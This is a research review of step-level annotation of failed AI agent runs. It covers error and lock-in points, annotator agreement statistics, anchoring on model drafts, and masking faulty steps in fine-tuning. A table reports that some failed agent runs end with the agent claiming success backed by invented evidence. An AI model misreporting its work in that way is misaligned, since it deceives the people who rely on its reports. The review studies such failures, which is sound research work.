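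Zhao and colleagues mark three points in each failed run instead of a single error step. The decisive error is the one that determines the failure, even if other errors came before it. Lock-in is the point after which the agent's actions only extend the error. The third point is the first visible sign that something is wrong.

In one of their cases, an agent has to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository fails without an error message, and the agent assumes it worked. By step 6, it has settled on the wrong directory. It writes every page there and sees no error until step 23, when the version-control program reports that the directory is not a repository.

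Half of all failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12 and a visible sign of failure by about step 16. The median gap between error and lock-in was one step, though the gaps varied widely. In 39% of runs both came at the same step, while in 20% the agent had more than ten steps between them in which it might have recovered. Those steps can include sensible attempts at repair, and labelling only the decisive error doesn't separate these attempts from the mistakes around them.

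### "Settled" is also a judgment

An annotator still has to decide when an agent has settled on a conclusion, which agents rarely state outright. In another case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent tries to create a shared directory using sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights. The reply is "sudo: not found", which means only that the program isn't installed. At step 2 the agent writes that it seems to lack sudo privileges and will try without them. At step 3 it states that it lacks permission and starts creating the directory somewhere else.

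The published example puts the error at step 2. Under the guideline in *TrajAudit*, an annotator could reasonably choose step 3, because "seems" and "try" suggest the agent was still testing the idea. The difference hardly matters for debugging the agent, but in training data it determines whether step 2 is an example of a sensible guess or a mistake.

Agents can also settle on a conclusion long before they act on it. Li and colleagues' automated labeller marks a step "incorrect" only if it changes something, so in the invoice run it should mark the edit in step 4 rather than the reasoning in step 3. Wang and colleagues' diagnostic tool has a similar weakness. It found the labelled step in 54% to 57% of runs when the error came near the middle, but in only 19% to 26% when it came in the first fifth. Of its wrong answers, 81% pointed to a step after the labelled one. It often missed a flawed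 plan and marked the later step where the plan first appeared in the code.

Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs had no single turning point, because the failure built up over several weak decisions. They acknowledge that labelling the first mistake simplifies these runs.

Knowing how the run ended may also make a commitment look more obvious than it was. Zhao and colleagues gave a model only the beginning of each run and asked whether lock-in had already happened. Even when given the task's requirements, the model recognised at most 28.8% of the cases where lock-in had happened. The model may have been a poor judge, but the result is another reason to judge a step by what could be foreseen when the agent took it.

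Qi and colleagues make the judgment easier to check by requiring evidence. In their pilot study, annotators could mark an error only if they could point to something specific, such as an instruction the agent broke or an observation it contradicted. "The agent seems off-track" was not enough. For the invoice run, an annotator could point out that the agent believed in an override in step 3 although its search in step 2 had found none. Agreement in the pilot was still only moderate, but a second annotator can at least check a cited contradiction. Annotators could also record both where the agent settles on an idea and where it first acts on it, which would preserve the difference between steps 3 and 4.

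Another approach compares runs instead of interpreting the agent's commitment. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) matches successful and failed runs by web agents on the same task wherever they reach the same state, then looks for where their next actions differ. The successful run shows how the task could have been completed from that state. For most agents, the most common first wrong action was opening the wrong item's page, but opening a page is often how an agent finds out that it's the wrong one. An annotator therefore still has to decide whether the agent was exploring when the runs diverged.

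### The redundant steps that nobody labels

If annotators mark only the first decisive error, the invoice run gets one label, at step 3. The repeated test in step 6 gets none. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, the median failed run has 27 steps and the median decisive error comes at step 7, so most of a typical failed run comes after the label. They sorted the runs by what the agent mainly did after lock-in:

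| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Runs dominated by repetition or ineffective checks account for 44% of the steps after lock-in. In a successful run, annotators would probably call many of these steps redundant. But the table can't replace step labels, because it lists only one behaviour per run and its assessment of the checks relies on hindsight. In the repository case, the command at step 23 came too late to save the run, but it was the first to reveal the mistake.

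A single label per run also omits many errors. Qi and colleagues looked for every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. Fifty of these were the critical errors, one for each run. Of the other 331, the agent later repaired 62%, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% had no effect on later steps. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) marks every error in runs by research agents, rather than just the first. Errors made up 17.4% of the annotated segments in failed runs and 6.3% in successful ones. This covers the mistakes much more fully, but every other segment is labelled "non-error", whether it was useful or not.

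Fan and colleagues' error-propagation rule would give step 6 a label, but the label would be "wrong" rather than "redundant".

Annotators can recognise this kind of redundancy even when a run fails. Step 6 repeats a test although nothing has changed since step 5, so the subsumption test works as well as it does in a successful run. Li and colleagues' automated prompts already label such steps "unuseful" in failed runs. But they instruct their human annotators to mark only the chain of errors in a failed run, so there are no human labels of redundant steps to check the model's labels against. An annotator who has read the whole run to trace its error could mark the obvious repetitions at the same time.

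## Why annotators disagree and what reduces it

Two people who read the same run often label its steps differently. If they can't agree on which steps are redundant, a developer who deletes those steps is acting on one person's opinion. Published agreement figures help readers judge how serious the problem is, but they need to know what the statistic measures, which runs it covers, and whether the annotators were people or models.

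### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of steps to which two annotators give the same label. It looks high whenever one label is very common, because two people who call nearly every step correct will mostly agree even if they label carelessly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator used each label as often as they actually did but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

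Suppose two annotators label 1,000 steps. Each marks 630 as correct, 320 as wrong and 50 as neutral, roughly the proportions in Fan and colleagues' benchmark. They choose entirely different steps as neutral but agree on the other 900, so raw agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is 0.63² + 0.32² + 0.05² ≈ 0.50, which gives

κ = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

The annotators didn't agree on a single neutral step, even though most readers would take 0.80 as a sign of reliable labels. The problem shows up only when "neutral or not" is treated as a separate question. Raw agreement is still 90%, but chance agreement is now 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. To show that people can recognise redundant steps, a study therefore has to report kappa for that label alone.

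The same thing happens with real labels. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) examined 225 runs by agents that monitor industrial equipment. A model and a human reviewer each looked for five types of hallucination. For "scope" hallucinations, in which an agent acts outside its role, they agreed on 88.9% of runs, with a kappa of 0.66. For "referential" hallucinations, in which an agent refers to something that never appeared earlier in the run, they agreed on slightly more runs, 90.7%, but kappa was only 0.18. The model flagged 10 runs as referential and the reviewers flagged 17, but both flagged only three of the same runs.

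Kappa was 0.456 for whether a run contained any hallucination. Badave and colleagues call this inter-annotator agreement, but it compares a model's labels with people's, so it doesn't measure how well two human reviewers would agree.

Kappa is also hard to compare across tasks. When annotators pick one step out of a long run, they almost never pick the same one by chance, so kappa is nearly equal to raw agreement. A kappa of 0.67 then means that two annotators chose the same step about two times in three. With only a few labels, the same kappa usually requires much higher raw agreement. Some studies use Fleiss' kappa, which handles three or more annotators, or Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for missing labels and ordered scales. On both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

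### When the figure leaves out the hardest runs

Three annotators labelled the critical error in each of 110 failed coding runs. Qi and colleagues dropped the 24 runs in which no two annotators chose the same step, and report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 for the remaining 86.

This selection raises the reported agreement. Every remaining run has at least one matching pair among its three pairs of annotators, so agreement could not have been lower than 33%. The reported figure of 66.7% implies that all three annotators agreed on 43 runs and only two agreed on the other 43. The dropped runs have no matching pairs, so including them lowers agreement to 52% (172 of 330 pairs).

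Dropping the runs was reasonable for a benchmark, because a step that only one person in three would choose is a poor reference answer. But someone planning to label new coding runs should expect agreement closer to 52%.

*BenchTrace* (2026) selects in a similar way. It compares the labels of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, only on failures that both had independently marked as "core". Even on these, kappa for failure type ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks.

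### How far apart people are on the cause of a failure

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports annotator agreement from before any disagreements were resolved. Twenty-two master's and doctoral students in computer science read failed runs by teams of agents. The runs average 156 steps, and a student typically needed 30 to 40 minutes for each. The student named the role responsible, such as the planner or the verifier, and the root step, the earliest step with a decisive error that was still unrepaired when the run ended.

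Two or three students labelled 294 of the runs independently, which gives 310 pairs of labels:

| Pairs of students | Number | Same step | 1–5 steps apart | 6–20 steps apart | More than 20 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 310 | 40.3% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 38.1% |
| Blamed the same role | 205 | 59.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 24.4% |
| Blamed different roles | 105 | 3.8% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 64.8% |

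Most of the disagreement was about what had gone wrong. Only 31 of the 185 mismatched pairs differed by five steps or fewer, and students who blamed different roles were typically 42 steps apart. If the students had recognised the same mistake and differed only on where it began, most of the gaps would have been small.

Li and colleagues reached a much higher kappa of 0.73 on a similar task, but they applied their own scheme and had access to the agent's environment. The students also read longer runs, often with several agents passing work to one another.

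### Judging whether a thought adds anything

The students looked for one serious error per run. Annotators labelling redundant steps have to decide whether a step contributed something, and most of the evidence on this judgment comes from models.

Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, train search agents using labels from the model QwQ-32B, which marks every step good or bad. As a check, Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled a sample of steps under the same rubric:

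| Type of step | Steps in sample | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning only | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |

Under this rubric, a step that brings no new information is bad. When labelling reasoning, the models therefore mostly had to decide whether a thought was redundant, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance. Kim and colleagues say this is because judging whether a thought provides "new useful information" is subjective.

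With only 50 steps, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.4, and even 0.4 would be lower than the figure for searches. The sample is also unusual, because steps that contain only reasoning make up 0.5% of the training data. Most thoughts instead come with a search or an answer and share its label, and the audit doesn't show how well the models would judge them.

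Kim and colleagues also labelled the steps of 50 runs themselves and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of them. This corresponds to a kappa of about 0.65 if both they and the model used "good" about as often as QwQ-32B did in the full dataset. They give no separate human figure for reasoning, so it is unclear whether people would do better on it than the two models did.

Agreeing on how efficient a whole run was may be easier than agreeing on which steps were wasted, since two raters can both give a run two out of five without agreeing on any wasted step. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), two models rated 60 runs by agents doing scientific work. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for efficient use of tools and 0.63 for correctness. The project treats these figures as a stand-in until three human experts have labelled 120 runs.

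### Finer categories

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, built a scheme for describing what an agent is doing. It has ten broad actions, such as planning and retrieval, which divide into 46 sub-actions and then 120 detailed categories. Gao and colleagues measured agreement at each level in three ways:

| Level | Two people, 90 passages | A person and a model, 36 passages | Three models, 523 passages |
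|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 120 categories | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.33 | 0.65 |

The two people agreed well on the broad actions but chose the same detailed category for only 30% of the passages. These categories describe behaviour rather than mistakes, but schemes with several types of redundant step probably have the same problem. Two annotators may agree that a call was redundant while one labels it exploratory and the other incorrect. It would make sense to ask first whether the step was redundant, and to report agreement on that separately from agreement on the type.

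At the most detailed level, the models agreed with one another about twice as well as with people. The samples differ, and the figures for the three models cover only passages that all three had selected. Still, models can evidently share an interpretation that people don't. High agreement between two models, as on final answers in *PRO-Step*, is therefore weak evidence that a person would give the same labels.

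Agreement is lower still when annotators have to find the relevant passages themselves. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), one person and the model GPT-OSS-120B marked behaviours in 56 steps, using ten similar groups. Their kappa for whether a step contained the behaviour was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model marked reasoning in 18 steps and the person in eight. A search appears in the record as a call, whereas almost any sentence in a thought could count as reasoning.

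### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreement comes from the instructions. Under Kim and colleagues' rubric, a search is good if it tries a new strategy after a failure and bad if it returns irrelevant documents. A search that tries a new strategy after a failure but finds nothing useful meets both conditions. Gao and colleagues' scheme illustrates two different categories with the same sentence, about an agent that refines its work after a failed first attempt.

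Badave and colleagues gave their human reviewers and their model judge different instructions. The reviewers were told not to count repetition alone as a hallucination, but the judge's prompt didn't mention repetition, and the judge often flagged it. The paper defines a referential hallucination as a reference to something absent from the earlier steps, while the prompt describes it as a reference to something that doesn't exist. If an agent quoted a reading from a real sensor that it had never checked, only the paper's definition would clearly apply. This difference in wording may explain part of the low kappa for referential hallucinations.

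Even with clear instructions, annotators can miss evidence or lack the knowledge to interpret it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, which has 223 steps, agents plan a trip on a $1,200 budget. At step 72, a search returns accommodation prices without saying whether they are per night. From step 73, an agent records them as totals for two nights, including $317 for the place it eventually books. Later agents check the budget more than once and correct a separate arithmetic mistake, but nobody questions the $317. Prices in this benchmark are per night, so two nights cost $634. With $596 for flights, the trip comes to $1,230 before food.

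To find this error, an annotator has to connect a price near step 73 with an itinerary at step 220 and know a pricing rule that the search result doesn't state. Length and missing knowledge often occur together, and the available figures don't separate their effects. In the data of Qi and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on 91% of the customer service runs but on at most 67% of the coding runs, which are four times as long and also require understanding unfamiliar code.

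The accommodation run also shows a problem with step boundaries. The agent made five records in a single message, which the log counts as steps 73 to 77. All five misread the price in the same way. The official root step is the first, 73, but the place that the agents booked appears in step 74. An annotator who chose 74 would have understood the failure and still counted as disagreeing. A tolerance of a few steps handles such cases, though such cases explain only a small part of the disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' data.

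Annotators also disagree when the guideline doesn't specify whether to judge a step by what the agent knew at the time or by how the step turned out. Annotators who use different standards will disagree about every sensible search that fails, so this omission affects the distinction between exploration and redundancy more than any other distinction.

Finally, a task may have several valid paths, as in the flight run, and a failure may have several causes. In the accommodation run, one annotator might blame the agent that misread the price and another the verifier that approved the budget. Zhang and colleagues settle this by always labelling the step that introduced the error, even when a check missed it. This rule makes the labels consistent, although the verifier also made a mistake.

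### Training annotators and giving them more information

The most common remedy for disagreement is a calibration round, in which annotators label some practice cases and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues' students first practised on 100 runs. Pairs chose the same root step 24.7% of the time, and 46.6% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Zhang and colleagues then improved how students navigated long records and noted evidence, but left the definition of the root step unchanged. Agreement in the main round was 40.3%.

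Gao and colleagues changed the definitions instead. Two of them labelled sentences from research papers that describe what agents do. After one batch of 15, they spent about an hour and a half discussing unclear definitions and writing rules for borderline cases. On 20 new sentences, kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.87 for broad actions and from 0.48 to 0.72 for sub-actions.

Both improvements are encouraging, but neither comes from a controlled comparison, because the second set of cases was different and may have been easier. With only 20 sentences, one more disagreement would lower kappa by roughly 0.06. Sentences from papers are also tidier than real traces, and on passages from real traces two people reached a kappa of only 0.44 for sub-actions.

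A reference solution or access to the agent's environment should help most where annotators lack knowledge. An annotator who doubts that a command could have worked can run it in the environment. But no study covered here labels the same runs with and without this help. Qi and colleagues' annotators had the details of the failing tests and still reached only about 52% on coding runs. A reference solution can also produce false agreement, as with RedundancyBench's action lists, if all annotators treat it as the only correct path.

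Li and colleagues had one annotator label all the runs on a task. This should make the labels more consistent between runs, but any misunderstanding will affect every run on that task. A second annotator still has to label a sample independently to catch such misunderstandings.

Leaving out most redundant actions, as the developers of *CUARewardBench* did, makes the remaining labels more reliable but leaves little to learn about redundancy.

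### Resolving disagreements or keeping them

When annotators disagree, a project can take a vote, ask an expert to decide or drop the case, and the choice affects the resulting data. In a pilot study, Qi and colleagues counted a step as an error only if all three annotators had marked it, and treated every other step as sound. If each annotator independently notices a certain kind of error 70% of the time, all three will notice it only 34% of the time, while at least two will notice it 78% of the time. The study's count of 381 errors in 50 runs is therefore probably too low.

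Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 for spotting non-critical errors but only 0.38 for labelling what became of each one (repaired, persistent or harmless). Qi and colleagues say they kept an outcome label only when all three annotators agreed, yet their published counts include all 331 non-critical errors. With a kappa of 0.38, the annotators can't have agreed on every error, so some labels must have been settled differently. This makes the finding that agents repaired 62% of these errors less certain.

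Adjudication, in which someone reviews the conflicting labels and decides, keeps more of the data. In *LongRCA Bench*, two experts examined each disagreement along with the students' written reasons. A final check of all 1,200 runs removed 60 that were still ambiguous or poorly supported. Unlike a vote, expert review can correct a majority that missed something. But adjudication produces one label even where two were defensible, so agreement figures should always come from the labels assigned before adjudication.

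*ReCast* (2026) uses human adjudication only where no two models agree. Three models each chose the root step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed in 766 runs and two agreed in another 346, so people reviewed only the remaining 384, which saved about three quarters of the human work. However, models sometimes make the same mistake, and people never review those cases. Reviewing a random sample of the unanimous cases would show how often this happens.

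Annotators should also be able to record that they are unsure. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Claude labelled failed runs and rated its confidence as high for 38 records, medium for 55 and low for two. Only one instance labelled each run, so these ratings can't be compared with actual agreement, but reviewers can still use them to decide where to start. Confidence has to be a separate field, because if annotators can express doubt only by choosing "neutral", that label will mix doubt with redundancy, as it does in PRM800K.

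Keeping every annotator's original label takes little effort and lets others test whether a result depends on the adjudication. Zhang and colleagues rescored six diagnostic methods 10,000 times on the 294 runs with several labels, each time picking one student's label at random for each run. For exact matches, the same method always came first, and the full ranking stayed the same in 98% of the draws. When a prediction within five steps also counted as correct, the full ranking stayed the same in only 72%. The best method is therefore clear despite the disagreement, but small differences between the others may not be meaningful.

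Each annotator's label can also be used in training. If two of three annotators call a step good, a process reward model can learn a target of 2/3 instead of 1. But if redundant steps are also given a middle value, a score near the middle could mean either that the step was redundant or that annotators disagreed about whether it was wrong. Separate scores for correctness and redundancy would avoid this confusion. For root causes, Zhang and colleagues point to MP-Bench, a benchmark that accepts several plausible steps in the same run.

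### When people start from a model's label

Reading a long run takes so much time that many projects have a model draft the labels first. Annotators may then stay too close to the first answer they see, which is called anchoring. It is easy to miss because it makes agreement look better.

Suppose two annotators answer a yes-or-no question about a step, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of steps:

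0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Suppose both annotators now see the same draft, which is also right 80% of the time. Each accepts the draft without thinking on half of the steps, chosen independently. They both accept it on a quarter of the steps, where they always agree, and they still agree on 68% of the rest. Overall agreement rises from 68% to 76%, but each annotator is still right only 80% of the time.

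A draft can also improve the labels by drawing attention to evidence that a tired reader would have missed. Agreement should rise in either case, so the high figures that Fan and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues obtained with help from models are hard to interpret. In *Counsel* (2026), people assess a model's judgments of agent runs and reach an alpha of about 0.78. They agree well on whether a given verdict holds up, but they might not have reached the same verdict on their own.

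Telling annotators to ignore a model's verdict is a weak safeguard. Badave and colleagues describe their human review as blind, but the file for each run included the model's verdict, with the type and location of the hallucination. Reviewers were told to ignore the verdict until they had their own findings to compare with it. Some had probably already seen it by then, so the kappa of 0.456 may be higher than a truly blind review would have produced.

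Zhang and colleagues used a model more cautiously, to summarise what happened in each part of a run but not to judge what caused the failure. Students had to base their labels on the original record. A summary can still leave out the important step, but it doesn't give every student the same answer to start from.

Projects that need full drafts could hide them for a random sample of runs and compare the labels. They could also insert a few drafts they know are wrong and count how often annotators accept them. That would measure anchoring directly, whereas a high match rate between final labels and a model's suggestions could just mean that the model is right.

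### A tool for labelling steps

Annotrace, the workbench by Huang and colleagues, supports several of these remedies. It fixes the units to be labelled before annotators start, which removes one source of disagreement. It reads six trace formats and turns each run into an ordered list of steps, with delegated work nested inside the step that requested it. If a step contains smaller steps, only the smaller ones are selected for labelling by default, so that annotators don't label the same work twice. On 40 multi-agent runs, Annotrace found exactly the same 235 units that an earlier project had marked out by hand.

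In Annotrace, annotators write their own questions and possible answers, and a question can depend on an earlier answer. A model can suggest a starting set of questions and answers after reading ten randomly chosen runs. It can also draft answers to the questions annotators see. Annotrace records whether each answer came from a person or the model, and a draft never overwrites a person's answer. The records can be used to study anchoring later, but they don't prevent it if people read the draft first.

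The tool compares any two sets of labels question by question and reports raw agreement, kappa and a list of the disputed steps. The list is often more useful than the statistics because it shows annotators which definition needs work. Huang and colleagues report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82 in a test of two models on 22 answers from six runs. This shows that the comparison works, but gives little indication of how well people would agree when using the tool.

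One set of questions the model proposed asks whether a step was correct, with the answers "yes", "no" and "irrelevant". A harmless repeated query could reasonably get any of the three. Annotators could instead use the dependent questions to separate these judgments, first deciding whether the step contains a mistake. If it doesn't, they would decide whether it added anything the task needed and, if not, whether it was reasonable to try at the time. Each question would have its own kappa, but the kappas for later questions could cover only steps on which both annotators had given the same earlier answers. Those steps are probably easier, so each kappa should be reported with the number of steps compared.

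## Masking or keeping labelled steps in training

A developer who fine-tunes an agent on labelled runs can keep a step, mask it or discard the whole run. Most published tests of masking cover wrong steps. Only a few cover redundant ones, and their results conflict.

### One weight per step

The standard fine-tuning loss counts every step equally. Slinko and colleagues add a weight w for each step t of each run i:

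loss = −Σᵢ Σₜ wᵢₜ log p(thoughtᵢₜ, actionᵢₜ | requestᵢ, all steps before t).

A step with weight 1 is kept, and training makes the agent more likely to produce it in the same situation. A step with weight 0 is masked. The step and its observation stay in the context, so the agent learns how to continue after the step but not to produce it. If the developer discards the whole run, the agent doesn't learn how to continue either.

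Masking a step stops training from making it more likely but doesn't make it less likely, so an agent that already tends to misread policies may keep doing so.

In the flight run, masking step 4 keeps the agent from learning the repeated query and has almost no downside. The agent still learns the later steps from a context that contains the repeated query, however.

Step 6 is harder because its thought misreads the policy while its action sensibly retries a failed request. Keeping the step teaches both, and masking it loses both. The loss could treat them separately, since

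log p(thought, action) = log p(thought) + log p(action | thought),

with everything before the step as context in each term. A developer could give the thought a weight of 0 and the action a weight of 1. The studies below use one weight for the whole step. Another option is to rewrite the faulty text, which in *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a project on robot planners, led to 64.6% success against 55.2% for masking alone.

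Step 7, the correction, should keep its full weight, and step 6 should stay in the context. A developer who accepts only runs without errors would discard the flight run and lose the correction.

*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) uses masking on runs where a teacher model wrote a correction right after each error. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) does something similar for image-editing agents. Edits that made the picture worse stay in the context, but the agent doesn't learn to imitate them.

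### Masking harmful steps in failed coding runs

Developers usually fine-tune only on successful runs, which can waste most of their data. Slinko and colleagues used a collection of some 25,000 coding runs, about 61% of which had failed. They checked 20 runs by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps were mistakes, even in the failed runs. Their method, Step Rejection Fine-Tuning, therefore keeps failed runs and masks the bad steps.

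They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs. A critic model, Claude 4 Sonnet, labelled each step good, harmful or unnecessary without being told how the run had ended. Labelling 5,000 runs cost $660, or about 13 cents each. In the main experiment, only harmful steps in failed runs got a weight of 0. Unnecessary steps kept a weight of 1, the same as good ones.

The student model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Slinko and colleagues tested each trained version seven times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified:

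| Training runs | Harmful steps masked | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 successful | None | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | None | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | In failed runs | 32.2% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | In all runs | 29.4% |
| 5,000 failed | None | 28.5% (three trained models) |
| 5,000 failed | In failed runs | 29.7% (two trained models) |

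Before training, the student solved 7.0%. Failed runs alone raised this to 28.5%, so they evidently contain a great deal worth learning.

Adding failed runs to the successful ones lowered the score by 2.4 points when no steps were masked, but raised it by 1.3 points when the harmful steps were masked. Masking harmful steps in the successful runs as well lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, a drop that Slinko and colleagues don't explain.

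### How much the gain can bear

The critic was not very accurate on the 444 steps that Slinko and colleagues labelled by hand:

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.660 | 0.835 | 0.737 |
| Unnecessary | 0.253 | 0.221 | 0.236 |
| Harmful | 0.604 | 0.282 | 0.384 |

On the 444 steps, about four in ten of the steps the critic marked as harmful were not harmful, and it missed 72% of the harmful ones. It marked 7.1% of the steps in failed runs as harmful. If its precision and recall were the same there, about 15% of the steps in failed runs were really harmful. The masked steps would then be made up of harmful steps (roughly 4% of all steps in failed runs) and steps that weren't harmful (roughly 3%), so the student still learned to imitate most of the harmful steps.

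The critic's low F1 for unnecessary steps matters less, because those steps had the same weight as good ones. It would matter a lot if a developer used the critic to mask or delete them.

The gain from masking may also be partly due to chance. Slinko and colleagues report that masking beat training on successful runs alone by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points. They also report that two models trained on the same data with different random seeds differ by 1.1 points on average, even after seven tests of each. If these differences follow a normal distribution, about one pair in three will differ by 1.3 points or more. Each side of the masking comparison appears to rest on a single trained model, and if so, repeated testing can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of seed.

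The 3.7-point gain over unmasked training on the same runs is harder to attribute to chance, which should produce a difference that large in fewer than one pair in a hundred. The 2.8-point drop from masking all runs is less certain, since about one pair in 24 should differ by that much by chance.

The comparison on failed runs alone is the best controlled because it uses several trained models. The unmasked models scored 27.7%, 28.8% and 29.1%, and the masked ones 29.5% and 29.8%. Both masked models scored higher than all the unmasked ones, which would happen one time in ten if masking had no effect. The average gain was only 1.1 points, compared with 3.7 points on the mixed data, where masking affected about half as large a share of the training steps. Some of the 3.7-point gain is therefore probably luck.

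The results give moderate support for masking errors when a developer trains on failed runs, and weak support for including masked failed runs rather than leaving failed runs out. They provide no evidence about masking redundant steps, because Slinko and colleagues never masked those steps separately.

### Masking steps that triggered an error message

Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, need no critic. A program searches the terminal's output for error messages and masks the response that triggered each one. A typical case is a request to view lines 345 to 381 of a file with only 380 lines. Errors that come from reproducing a bug or running test files are exempt, because a coding agent often has to make a program fail to find out what is wrong with it. (The paper's introduction does list failing tests among the masked errors, which contradicts its description of the method.)

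Tao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on about 18,000 runs, with and without masking. They also compared mixed training with a curriculum that starts with easier tasks. The scores are again for SWE-bench Verified:

| Student | Order of tasks | No masking | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Mixed | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| 8B | Easier first | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| 32B | Mixed | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| 32B | Easier first | 50.4% | 52.6% |

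The paper doesn't report variance across seeds, but masking helped by 2.0 to 3.0 points in all four comparisons. Together, these results are better evidence for masking errors than any single comparison in the previous study.

Most of these runs were successful, so the gain seems to conflict with the drop that Slinko and colleagues found when they masked successful runs. The labels may explain the difference. An error message is a fairly reliable sign that something went wrong, whereas the critic's "harmful" label was often mistaken. The critic also judged steps against an imagined shortest path, so it could flag a sensible detour in a successful run. The two studies also used different students and data, so this explanation is a guess.

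In the flight run, the error-message rule would mask only step 5, a reasonable request that failed because of a network fault. The repeated query in step 4 and the misread policy in step 6 produced no error message, so the agent would learn both.

### Learning from runs that contain errors

If errors are bad examples, a developer might prefer runs without any. Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, tested this with agents that analyse satellite data by writing Python code. They used three training sets, each with 100 runs on each of 12 tasks:

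- **Error-free.** People checked that the code was correct throughout, and a model wrote the thoughts to go with it.
- **Unmasked.** A teacher model's successful runs, including its failed attempts and recoveries, with every step kept.
- **Masked.** The same runs, but with the erroneous steps masked.

They then tested the students on 176 other tasks. The error rate is the share of an agent's steps that led to an error or broke the rules of the environment:

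| Student | Training | Tasks solved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Error-free | 33.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Unmasked | 37.5% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Masked | 41.5% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 19.3% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Error-free | 35.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unmasked | 44.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Masked | 46.6% | 18.0% |

Students trained on error-free runs made errors more often than they had before training. Ouyang and colleagues explain that these students had never seen how to recover, so one error tended to lead to another. This is plausible, but the error-free runs also follow manually checked code, whereas the teacher worked out its own solutions to the tasks and probably produced more varied runs.

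The comparison between masked and unmasked training is cleaner because the runs are otherwise identical. Masking lowered the error rate by 5.3 points for the smaller student and 5.7 for the larger. The gains in solved tasks are less certain because they are small, at seven tasks for the smaller student and three for the larger.

Errors and recoveries don't always make better training data. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared the shortest and longest successful runs by the same teacher on the same tasks. The longest runs averaged 3.8 steps with errors, and the shortest averaged 2.7. A 32B student solved 12.7% of test tasks after training on the longest runs and 13.9% after training on the shortest. The gap is small, and longer runs differ in more than their number of errors, but they didn't help. Agents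 probably need some examples of recovery but don't keep benefiting as more are added.

Ouyang and colleagues' masking also covers some redundant steps, because their environment treats a step as an error if it resubmits identical code or repeats a tool call with the same inputs. They masked 2,887 of 17,816 steps but don't report how many were repeats, so we can't tell from their result whether masking redundant steps helps. In the flight run, the rule would mask the repeated query in step 4. It might also mask the retry in step 6, which repeats the failed request for the fare record.

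### Masking steps that are sound

To test redundancy, a study has to mask steps that contain no mistake. *ATLaS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. GPT-4o selected at most 30% of the steps in each expert run as "critical", meaning that they made a plan, noticed something important, took a decisive action or corrected a mistake. All other steps stayed in the context but were masked.

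| Steps trained on | Average score, ten environments used in training | Average score, four new environments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| The 30% the student found least predictable | 53.2 | 22.1 |
| The 30% GPT-4o called critical | 65.9 | 38.4 |

Training on fewer than a third of the steps worked better than training on all of them, if they were the right steps. Many of the masked steps were necessary but routine, such as looking up the customer in step 1 of the flight run, which the student could probably do already. The experiment shows that developers can mask many sound steps without harm, but it doesn't separate the effect of masking redundant steps from that of masking routine ones.

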